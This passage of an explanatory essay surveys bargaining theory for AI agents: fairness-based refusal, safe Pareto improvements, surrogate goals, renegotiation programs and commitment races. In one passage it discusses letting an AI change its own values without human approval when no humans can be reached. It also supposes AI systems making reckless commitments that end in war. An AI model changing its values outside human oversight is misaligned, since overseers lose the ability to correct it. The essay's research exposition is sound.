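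Yudkowsky hopes that incentives will lead agents to similar views of what is fair. If others will hold you to what they think is your fair share, you can't gain by claiming more, and you have no reason to claim less. Agents therefore benefit from finding a fair point that everyone recognizes, but these incentives don't determine which point that is.

The calculation also requires knowing the other agent's utilities. An agent that wants (11, 13) could pretend that the deal is worth only 12 to it, and you would then accept every time.

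### Whether refusing is itself a threat

A responder that announces it will refuse $4 with 17% probability is declaring that it will harm both the proposer and itself unless it gets a better offer. This has the form of a threat, and in July 2026 people on LessWrong were still discussing whether it is one. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that such a responder gains a reputation for acting rationally under a systematic decision theory, not for being usefully irrational.

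But a responder that thinks $9 is its fair share can use the same policy to enforce that view, refusing an even split about 80% of the time. We can call one refusal a defence and the other a threat only if we already know which division is fair. The policy does have a practical advantage over an ordinary threat, because it punishes a proposer no more than is needed to make an unfair offer unprofitable.

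An agent can use the same calculation to respond to someone else's threat. Suppose the other driver in Chicken has committed to Dare, and you think 3 each is fair. If you Swerve with probability 6/7, the other driver expects 5 × 6/7 − 9 × 1/7 = 3, so it gains nothing from its commitment. You expect about −0.43, which is much better than the −9 from always driving on but worse than the 1 from always swerving. You accept a one-in-seven chance of a crash so that drivers who can predict your behavior have no reason to commit to Dare.

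### Agents that do not respond

This is worth doing only if enough drivers respond to your policy. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a policy of making fair demands and refusing unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other agent chooses its best reply to it. The other agent may refuse to let its demand depend on your policy for the same reason you refuse to let your policy depend on its demand, which is to avoid being exploited.

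DiGiovanni also questions whether agents would agree to use Yudkowsky's lists. In his example, an AI called Clippy is confident that another called Friendly would back down if they didn't use the lists, and doesn't think a conflict would be very damaging. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly has less to fear from a conflict and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

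These objections show that an agent can't choose its penalty from its fair point alone. It also needs to estimate how many of the agents it meets will foresee its refusals and change their demands, and how much it will lose to those that don't. The objections don't show that always giving in or always refusing would be better.

With three or more agents, you also have to decide whom to punish. An offer may give agent 2 more than you think fair and agent 3 less, and refusing it would hurt both. If the others disagree about what you deserve, Armstrong's rule doesn't determine your payoff. Garrabrant's theorem covers any number of agents, but it guarantees only that their fair sets overlap. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent feels safe only when it defects, the overlap contains only mutual defection.

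## Safe Pareto improvements: gaining without agreeing on what is fair

Under Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's rules, agents with conflicting ideas of fairness always waste some of what they could have gained. Another approach is to make their disagreement less harmful without resolving it. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and some better off, whatever their original strategies were.

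*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries both want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or give way, and can raise an army or send only its leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so each does better by raising an army, whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Neither parliament knows whether to demand the desert, so each leaves the decision to a commission of experts.

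The parliaments can improve on this by telling their commissions to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards and penalties, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless clash between two leaders instead of a war. The parliaments don't have to estimate how likely a clash is, or agree on who should have the desert.

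### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who, instead of going to war over a territory, hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting it as it would have had in the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each party, the first party has a 60% chance of winning the war, and fighting would reduce each party's payoff by 20. War gives them expected payoffs of 40 and 20, and the lottery gives them 60 and 40. An equal split would also be better for both than war, but the stronger party might think it unfair.

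The parties still have to agree on the lottery's odds. If each thinks it would win a war 80% of the time, each expects 60 from fighting, but only 50 from a lottery with even odds. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a version in which the parties accept the result of a simulated war. If both trust the simulation, each expects the same chance of winning as in a real war and saves the 20 it would lose by fighting.

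A *surrogate goal* is something an agent starts to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally valued. Suppose an extortionist could wipe a hospital's records. The hospital hands its negotiations to an AI system that also cares about a worthless file, and gives in to threats against the file as often as to threats against the records. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the extortionist than wiping the records, the extortionist does better by threatening the file. When the AI refuses to pay, the hospital loses only the file.

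The AI has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often when the file was at stake, the extortionist would go back to threatening the records. If it gave in more often, the hospital would pay more than before. DiGiovanni adds that an extortionist who doubts whether the AI cares about the file may need a larger saving to switch.

### Chicken with less at stake

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a numerical example of an SPI for Chicken. They add an option for the second driver, Concede, which yields 8 for the first driver and 0 for the second whatever the first driver does. The second driver never Concedes, because swerving always gets it at least 1. But Concede has a total payoff of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken totals more than 6.

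The drivers agree to play a *token game* before they drive. Each secretly writes Dare or Swerve on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words have no effect of their own, but the drivers have committed to bring about these payoffs:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in Chicken has become 0.5v + 2.5. To produce (5, 3), the second driver Concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8. The first driver gives 4 instead to produce (4, 4), and 5 to produce (3, 5). To produce (−2, −2), the drivers use a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

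Removing all chance of a crash could leave one driver worse off than in ordinary Chicken. Suppose the drivers replaced (−2, −2) with (4, 4). Daring would then be better whatever the other driver did, so both would Dare and get 4. A driver who expected to win 5 in ordinary Chicken would refuse to switch to that game.

With the payoffs in the table, the switch can't make such a driver worse off. In both games, Daring rather than Swerving loses five times as much against a driver who Dares as it gains against one who Swerves, so a driver should Dare if it thinks the other will Dare with a probability below 1/6. A driver who plans to Dare and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will too expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 from Chicken and 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3 from the token game. A driver who is certain of winning expects 5 from both. Each driver can therefore accept the token game even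 if both expect to win, although both would reject a coin toss worth 3.

### Why the agents should play both games alike

Halving an agent's payoffs and adding 2.5 only changes the unit and zero of its utility, so its choices stay the same as long as it has the same beliefs about what the other agent will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, and that removing an action that is always worse than some other action doesn't change how agents play.

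To show that these assumptions are consistent, they imagine that each agent owns a book containing one example of every possible game structure, with a recommended action for each. The agent removes any action that is always worse than another action, looks up the game that remains, and follows the recommendation. This agent satisfies both assumptions even if the book's advice is bad.

Real agents may play two games with the same structure differently. People often coordinate on an option because its name or setting makes it stand out, and writing a word on paper is a different setting from driving at another car. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. This preserves the assumption but makes it harder to tell whether two real situations have the same structure.

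The assumption about removing actions also fails in some settings. Cooperating is always worse than defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be sensible when the players meet repeatedly or can make further commitments. And if an SPI rescales one agent's payoffs but not the other's, agents who follow the egalitarian or utilitarian solution may play the new game differently, because those solutions aren't scale-invariant.

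### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments have no beliefs about how likely each outcome is. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether agents who have such beliefs and maximize expected utility would also choose SPIs. Their agents play a program game, and each can submit a *renegotiation program* built around its default, the program it would otherwise have submitted. The renegotiation program works as follows.

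1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both agents.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, each plays its part in it. Otherwise, both do what their defaults would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2". If both programs propose Slot 3 for this clash, each agent gets 1 instead of 0.

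An agent loses nothing by wrapping its default in this way if other programs don't punish it for doing so. When the programs propose the same outcome, the agent does at least as well as before. When they don't, both programs do what their defaults would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that agents will use renegotiation programs if they are certain that nobody punishes renegotiation and prefer to renegotiate when it doesn't change their expected payoff.

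However, two agents that propose different outcomes still face the problem they started with. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. If they don't, the defaults apply. The agents have no reason to disagree about the selection rule, because they can reach the same result under any rule by changing the sets they name. They only need to use the same rule, just as they need a common programming language.

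A program's set can also depend on what the other program would accept. Suppose agent 2 would accept either Slot 3 or a lottery worth 2 to agent 1 and 0.8 to agent 2. If agent 1 always accepts Slot 3, the selection rule might choose it, and agent 1 would get 1 less than from the lottery. Agent 1 can avoid this by accepting Slot 3 only when the other program rejects everything agent 1 likes better.

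### The Pareto meet minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* is the pair of payoffs that gives each agent the lowest payoff it gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier. In the Scheduling Game, the frontier runs from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain beliefs, each agent is willing to renegotiate at least this far.

Suppose the agents would otherwise get (0, 0). Agent 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and agent 1 at least 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Agent 2 adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). These additions overlap only at (1, 1), so the agents meet in Slot 3 even if their sets overlap nowhere else.

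To show that agent 1 can't lose by adding these outcomes, we compare what happens with and without them against any program agent 2 might submit.

- If agent 2's program accepts none of the new outcomes, the overlap stays the same, and so does the result.
- If it accepts some of them, every outcome that joins the overlap is at least as good for both agents as what they would otherwise have got. The new result is therefore at least as good for agent 1, provided that the selection rule never makes anyone worse off when such outcomes become available.

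The same argument applies to agent 2. If both add these outcomes, each gets at least its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum.

The proof requires each agent to be certain that a program that never renegotiates will treat the agent's program just as it would treat the default. The agent must also be certain that a program that does renegotiate won't respond to the extra outcomes by withdrawing others. The theorem shows only that adding the outcomes never lowers the agent's expected payoff. To conclude that agents will add them, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents prefer larger sets of outcomes when the expected payoff is the same.

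The second belief is plausible because agent 1 gives up no bargaining power. At (1, 1), agent 2 gets what it would get by accepting Slot 1, so it gains nothing by holding out. The outcome (1, 1) is also consistent with refusing unfair offers, because any fair point on the frontier gives agent 2 at least 1, so agent 2 never gets more than agent 1 thinks is fair.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad disagreement is. In Chicken, the Pareto meet minimum is also (1, 1), which is far better than a crash at (−9, −9). When two agents divide a pie, the minimum is (0, 0), the same as no deal. The guarantee therefore protects agents from outcomes worse than giving in completely, but it doesn't ensure they share the gains from cooperation.

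If agent 1 also offered a coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2, agent 2 could get 2 by holding out instead of the 1 it would get by giving in. Even if agent 2 would otherwise have accepted Slot 1, it now has a reason to refuse it and wait for the coin toss. Agent 1 can therefore no longer be confident that a more generous offer won't leave it worse off.

More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this problem. Suppose each agent thinks the other will probably settle in the last round for only slightly more than 1. Each then offers the other only a tiny improvement in every round. Both gain each time, but they can finish at about (1.01, 1.01), when a coin toss would give them an expected 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with such beliefs can end up arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum, however many rounds there are.

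### Promises that others can check afterwards

In the desert example, each country has to know that the other's commission is pursuing the altered goals. This is hard to verify if people make the decisions in their heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check afterwards from the agents' actions. A court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce such promises.

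The simplest commitment that others can check afterwards is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. Token games can also be checked, because anyone can see what the agents wrote and whether they kept their promises. If agents can credibly reveal what they would have done, they can also promise to replace each bad combination of actions with a better one. A safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the agents might otherwise reach an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal.

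A token game doesn't always require payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim its disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy. They get 2 each if both make announcements and −10 each if both send navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but it would do worse than if it claimed only the disputed part, whatever the other did.

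If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, however, that country gets 8 and the other −1, for a total of 7. The countries can use this outcome in a token game that turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2. To turn (5, 0) into (5, 2), they hold a lottery that gives the first country 8 and the second −1 with probability 2/3, and the reverse otherwise. When both would have sent navies, they toss a coin between war and joint announcements, which gives each an expected −4 instead of −10. (The paper gives this payoff as −5.5, but the formula requires −4.)

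### When an SPI exists

A token game can't improve an outcome that is already Pareto-optimal, so it has to leave that outcome's payoffs unchanged. It also has to change each agent's payoff from v to mv + b, with m positive. If two outcomes with different payoffs must both stay the same, then m = 1 and b = 0, so no payoffs change. Ordinary Chicken therefore has no SPI of this kind, since (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all Pareto-optimal.

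Two agents can always use a token game to get an SPI if none of the outcomes they might otherwise reach is Pareto-optimal. If exactly one is, whether they can depends mainly on whether it gives each agent its highest or lowest payoff among those outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper adds three kinds of commitment that make SPIs possible in more games.

**Transferring utility.** If agents can transfer utility, only outcomes with the largest total payoff have to stay the same. Suppose the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for Daring while the other Swerves. This outcome, (6, 1), now has the largest total, 7. The drivers can change each of the first driver's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leave the second driver's alone. The first driver then gets −6 instead of −9 in a crash. The drivers don't need an extra option like Concede, but only the first driver gains.

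**Burning utility.** An agent can also promise to destroy some of its own payoff. This is useful when the game's structure requires that payoff to stay low. In one of the paper's examples, an SPI has to turn (4, 0) into (5, 0), but every available outcome that is better for agent 1 is also better for agent 2. The agents can play an outcome worth (5, 5) and have agent 2 burn its 5. If an SPI exists only because agents can burn utility, at most one of the two agents strictly gains from it.

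In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so even transfers don't allow an SPI. But the drivers can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write Dare. If both do, they avoid the crash by choosing an outcome worth 6 in total, then pay the buyer 24. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a real crash, so the contract doesn't change how they should play. If the buyer expects each driver to Dare with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises each driver's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3.

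This works only if the buyer can't influence the drivers and the drivers can't commit to Daring before the sale to raise the price. The drivers must also learn the price only after they play, so that it doesn't change what they expect of each other. The buyer may lose money on the contract. If a buyer will pay something for any contract that might pay out, the method fails only when every outcome the agents might reach already has the largest possible total.

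### Finding SPIs, and how often they exist

Some kinds of SPI are hard to compute. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete if agents can restrict their representatives' actions and alter their goals, so no known method solves all such problems quickly as the games grow. The same is true of disarmament. In token games where agents can use lotteries, however, linear programming finds SPIs efficiently, with or without burning and transfers.

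In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study the problem of deciding whether one game is an SPI on another, given assumptions about how agents play related games. They show that this is computationally hard for arbitrary assumptions but tractable for a natural class that includes the assumptions about matching structures and always-worse actions.

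To find out how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and removed any action that was always worse than another. To compare SPIs, they calculated each agent's average gain, treating all the remaining outcomes as equally likely.

| What the agents can commit to | An SPI exists | Only one agent can gain | Both prefer the same SPI | They prefer different SPIs |
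|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| altered goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| a token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| a token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| a single agreed outcome with transfers | 10.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| altered goals with transfers | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| a token game with transfers | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

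Token games without payments were only slightly more useful than an ordinary agreement on one outcome. Adding payments made a large difference, but in 71% of the games where payments allowed an SPI, only one agent could gain. The other agent has no reason to refuse such an SPI or to help set it up. The experiment assumes that agents can pay any amount without loss. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution gave similar results, but random payoffs rarely resemble those of a real negotiation, so the rates are better evidence about which commitments are more powerful than about how often negotiators could use them.

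### Insisting on different SPIs

An SPI lets agents gain without agreeing on a fair outcome, but they may disagree about which SPI to use. In Chicken with Concede, the drivers could also add 1 to every payoff. A driver who expects to win prefers this, because it turns 5 into 6, while 0.5v + 2.5 leaves 5 unchanged. A driver who fears a crash prefers 0.5v + 2.5, because it turns −9 into −2, while adding 1 turns it into only −8. The drivers could also add 2 to one driver's payoffs and nothing to the other's, and each would like to be the one who gains. They are therefore bargaining again, this time over the SPI, with ordinary Chicken as the disagreement point.

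The Pareto meet minimum partly solves this problem, because agents can reach it without first agreeing on a particular improvement. They may still have to bargain over any further gain. In the random games, both agents nearly always preferred the same SPI when it involved altering their representatives' goals. With transfers, they disagreed more often, because one agent could gain at the other's expense.

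Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which DiGiovanni discusses. Even if an SPI is better for everyone than the default, it doesn't follow that an agent should choose it over every other strategy. For example, a country that expected the other to give way might do better still by ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army. Renegotiation programs avoid much of this problem because an agent can use any program as its default, including one that makes that demand.

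### When safer conflict invites higher demands

An SPI improves on the strategies agents submit, but agents may submit more aggressive strategies if they expect an SPI to protect them. In the Scheduling Game, suppose agent 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that agent 2 will give way to "always Slot 1" and an 80% chance that it will submit "always Slot 2". Without renegotiation, insisting on Slot 1 has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for agent 1, so it accepts Slot 2 and gets 1. If renegotiation turns a clash into Slot 3, insisting has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so agent 1 insists. If agent 2 does submit "always Slot 2", it then gets 1, whereas it would have got 3 without renegotiation.

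Agent 2 may therefore want some assurance before it takes part. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that it could impose on agent 1.

*Participation independence* requires agent 1 to make the same demand it would make if agent 2 did not take part in the SPI. Agent 1 meets this condition in the example because it submits its program without seeing agent 2's, and its default is "always Slot 1" whether or not agent 2 renegotiates. Agent 2 therefore can't lower agent 1's demand by refusing to renegotiate. If it refuses, it gets 0 from the clash instead of 1.

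*Foreknowledge independence* requires agent 1 to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that agent 2 would not renegotiate. Agent 1 fails this test, because with that knowledge it would have accepted Slot 2. If agent 2 does not renegotiate, they don't meet, although they would have met in Slot 2 if agent 1 had not counted on an SPI. An agent that satisfies foreknowledge independence does not cause such extra conflicts.

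In the simultaneous setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence and their assumptions about beliefs are enough. DiGiovanni is less sure whether agents should also require foreknowledge independence, and treats both definitions as provisional. The difference between the two conditions matters for when an agent adopts a surrogate goal. If the hospital's AI cares about the file before it decides which threats to resist, it has no reason to be reckless. If the hospital decides first, knowing that future threats will target a worthless file, it has a reason to resist more of them.

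A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war left nobody to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would help everyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

### Punishment and verification

The theorem about the Pareto meet minimum assumes that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni defends this assumption by arguing that agent 1 can offer its fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who use SPIs. If agent 2 bargained harder, it would lose the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder.

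But the program that DiGiovanni and colleagues published doesn't include this condition. It offers the fallback to any program of the same general type, so agent 2 risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 will accept Slot 3 anyway, it can reject everything except Slot 2 and Slot 3 without risking a missed meeting. DiGiovanni now thinks the program needs reworking. Making the offer conditional seems to be a simple fix, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally.

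Agent 2 might also demand more simply because agent 1 uses SPIs, without reading the rest of agent 1's program. It might do this if it worries that agent 1 will exploit it for studying the program closely and adjusting its demands. A carefully worded condition in the program wouldn't deter agent 2, because agent 2 wouldn't read it.

Agent 2 can't know whether its willingness to renegotiate has led agent 1 to demand more unless it knows what agent 1 would have demanded otherwise. In a program game, agent 2 can work this out from agent 1's source code, but a government or a company usually can't prove what it would have demanded. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem. If an agent gives its AI a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to the AI, others may only need to verify that the AI has the new goal. Whether that would be enough is an open question.

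## Whether rational agents would choose the same solution

Agents need safe Pareto improvements only because their demands may clash. Yudkowsky and others expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid such clashes, because they would see that a clash hurts them both and would reach the Pareto frontier together. DiGiovanni and Martín Soto, who have studied bargaining between advanced AI systems, know of no convincing argument that agents with different histories would come to share priors or a notion of fairness.

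The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to the arguments people give for being sure of it. Soto is less optimistic, and sees less than a 50% chance that superintelligent agents could easily coordinate on Pareto-optimal outcomes without racing to commit.

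### The case for convergence

According to standard game theory, two rational agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, however well they know each other. Yudkowsky suspected that such agents would find a better outcome, and he developed a new decision theory to show how. He recommends similar skepticism about the claim that rational bargainers must race to commit. He thinks it would be especially odd if the agent that thought less came out ahead because it committed sooner.

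His main argument is that committing early helps an agent only if the other agent gives in. The other agent can instead refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, no matter how early the first agent committed.

In Chicken, this policy means Swerving with probability 6/7 against a driver who has committed to Dare. Suppose every driver you might meet either follows this policy or always Dares. Committing to Dare gets you an average of 3 against drivers who follow the policy, no more than if you both agreed to Swerve, and −9 against drivers who always Dare. So nobody in this population has a reason to race to commit to Dare.

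Yudkowsky also argues that updateless agents need not be afraid to learn about each other. An updateless agent decides in advance how to respond to whatever it might learn, and it can always decide to respond as if it had learned nothing. Judged by its own prior, information can therefore hurt it only if someone punishes it for knowing.

This is a strong argument about how agents should treat bullies, but agents can't use it to work out what is fair. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he can't derive his policy from first principles, and that he was describing properties a solution should have. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn the policy into a general decision theory. Dai thinks the solution may instead be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

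*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 online post, made the bolder argument that superintelligent agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the procedure might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster.

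### The race to commit first

In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions" (quoted in Wolitzky). Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a model in 1982. Each agent first demands a share of the pie, then privately learns its penalty for backing down and decides whether to do so. If the demands are incompatible and neither agent backs down, there is no deal.

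Suppose both agents value the pie linearly and each has demanded 0.6 of it. Each would incur a penalty between 0 and 0.5 for backing down, with every amount equally likely. An agent that backs down gets 0.4, or 0.5 if the other backs down too, minus its penalty. In equilibrium, each agent backs down if its penalty is below 0.2, which happens 40% of the time. Both therefore stand firm and get nothing 36% of the time.

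The chance to back down also makes high demands more tempting. If each agent's first demand is either 0.4 or 0.6, a clash now leaves each with 0.28 on average instead of zero. So agent 1 does better to demand 0.6 if it thinks agent 2 is more than 37.5% likely to demand 0.4. In the ordinary demand game, the threshold was about 67%.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about future consequences are especially prone to such conflicts. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

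The relevant order here is the order in which agents learn about each other, which need not be chronological. An agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may realize that the opponent has already committed, and will then want to give way, so it has a reason to commit before it thinks. As a result, agents may make their most important commitments when they know the least. Kokotajlo compares this to a game in which everyone would benefit from waiting, but each player gains by moving slightly before the others.

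Even a commitment meant only for self-defence can be dangerous. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. If they were dividing the pie, they would lose all of it because they disagreed about 5%.

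### Different priors, clashing policies

Updateless agents don't need to race to make binding commitments, but they can still clash if their priors lead them to incompatible policies.

Suppose you might meet two kinds of driver. Responsive drivers Swerve if they can see that you will Dare whatever they do, and otherwise Dare. Stubborn drivers always Dare. Always Daring gets you 5 against a responsive driver and −9 against a stubborn one. Swerving whenever the other driver is set to Dare gets you 1 against both. Always Daring is therefore better if you think more than five drivers in seven are responsive.

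If two updateless drivers each start out 80% sure that the other is responsive, both Dare and crash. Either could Swerve when it sees the other coming, but a policy of doing so looked worse in advance. DiGiovanni says in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless agents who refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands are again playing simultaneous Chicken.

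In models of reputation, the outcome can depend heavily on what agents believe about each other's commitments. Wolitzky describes a contest in which two agents fight over a prize until one gives up. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and each day of fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 1. In the equilibrium where both give up at random, each gives up just often enough to make the other indifferent between fighting on and stopping. Agent 1 therefore gives up at a rate of 1/2 per day and agent 2 at a rate of 1/4, so agent 2 wins two thirds of the time even though it values the prize less.

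Now suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being committed to fighting forever. As the fight goes on, each becomes more convinced that the other is committed. At these rates, agent 2 would take about nine days to become certain that agent 1 is committed, while agent 1 would take about eighteen days to become certain about agent 2. An agent that is certain its opponent is committed gives up immediately, so in equilibrium both have to reach certainty at the same time. This requires agent 2 to give up at the very start with 90% probability.

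The model assumes the agents agree that each has a 1% chance of being committed. Suppose agent 2 instead thinks its own chance is generally known to be 20%. It then expects agent 1 to give up at the start with 75% probability, while agent 1 still expects agent 2 to do so with 90% probability. If both follow their own plans, neither gives up at the start.

### Why agents may not correct the mismatch

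Agents who foresee such a clash might try to prevent it by learning more about each other. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers three ways Bob could try to make his demand compatible with Alice's when each submits a program to bargain on their behalf.

Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But if her program can detect whether he looked, Alice has a reason to make it demand more when he did, because someone who looks first is more likely to concede. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking.

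He could also submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would clash. Alice has the same reason to demand more from such a program. (The renegotiation programs described earlier avoid this problem, because they make concessions only to a program that treats them no worse than it would treat their defaults.)

Finally, Bob could rely on Alice to reason as he does, but this might fail because two agents who follow the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. DiGiovanni concludes that agents can't be sure of making compatible demands, but rejects the claim that clashes are inevitable.

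An agent can't avoid the problem by acting as if it moved first, either. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, points out that if both drivers in Chicken reason this way, they crash head-on and die. He traces the mistake to a confusion. If you are sure that you will act rationally and that your opponent can work out what is rational, you can infer that your opponent will expect whatever you end up doing. It doesn't follow that if you drove straight on, your opponent would have expected it and swerved.

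Gibbard compares this to winning two prizes worth $58 and $67, which you can collect only by giving the correct total. You are good at arithmetic, so if you are going to answer $130, the total is probably $130. But that is no reason to give that answer, since your answer doesn't change the total. An agent that can show its program to the other agent before the other decides is in a better position, because its choice then affects what the other does.

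Gibbard also doubts that rationality always allows only one choice. If it allows several, you can know that your opponent is rational and still not know what they will do. DiGiovanni cites a similar argument from David Pearce in 1984, that players can deduce each other's strategies by imagining themselves in the other's place only if there is a unique rational strategy, which theorists often assume without showing it.

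Experience might teach agents what to expect from each other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players who meet repeatedly eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, as long as their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do. DiGiovanni replies that Alice may know Bob only from his smaller negotiations with other opponents, under different rules, and that Bob's own beliefs have changed since. It isn't clear how she should extrapolate from this record to a single bargain with much higher stakes. Even for players who meet repeatedly, the theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they will approach.

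Soto argues that greater intelligence won't necessarily help agents overcome these difficulties, because some tasks get harder as the agent gets better. As a Go program improves, it becomes more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable bargainers can find better ways both to coordinate and to take a slightly larger share for themselves. Greater intelligence helps overall only if the ability to coordinate grows faster than the ability to take more.

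This shows that we can't assume agents will find a solution merely because they are intelligent, though it doesn't show that they will fail. Programs that read each other's code made mutual cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents may find similar devices for bargaining, but they may have to bargain before they find them. In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a reader suggested leaving these problems to future AI systems. DiGiovanni replied that early systems might make bad commitments before they could reason well about commitments, or that people might make bad commitments on their behalf.

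Selection could also favour some policies over others. Soto compares an agent committed to Dare in every encounter to a gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds. The agent does very well against opponents who give way, but may not survive those who don't. An agent that always adapts to its opponent avoids crashes, but can gradually lose its resources to opponents who exploit it. It is hard to say which agent would last longer without knowing which opponents they would meet.

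### Open-minded updatelessness

A policy can also be bad because the agent overlooked something when choosing it. Suppose Alice always Dares because it has never occurred to her that some drivers are stubborn. A strictly updateless Alice would keep Daring even when a stubborn driver is heading straight for her, because on her original prior every driver would have given way.

Under *open-minded updatelessness*, an agent that discovers a new possibility asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best on that prior. Alice can Swerve if she decides she should have thought at least two drivers in seven were stubborn, but if she decides she should have thought only one in ten were, her best policy is still to Dare.

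Unlike an ordinary learner, Alice doesn't take into account that the approaching car makes this particular driver very likely to be stubborn. She uses the encounter only to notice that stubborn drivers exist, and then considers how common she should have expected them to be. This lets her correct her oversight without giving way to everyone who Dares.

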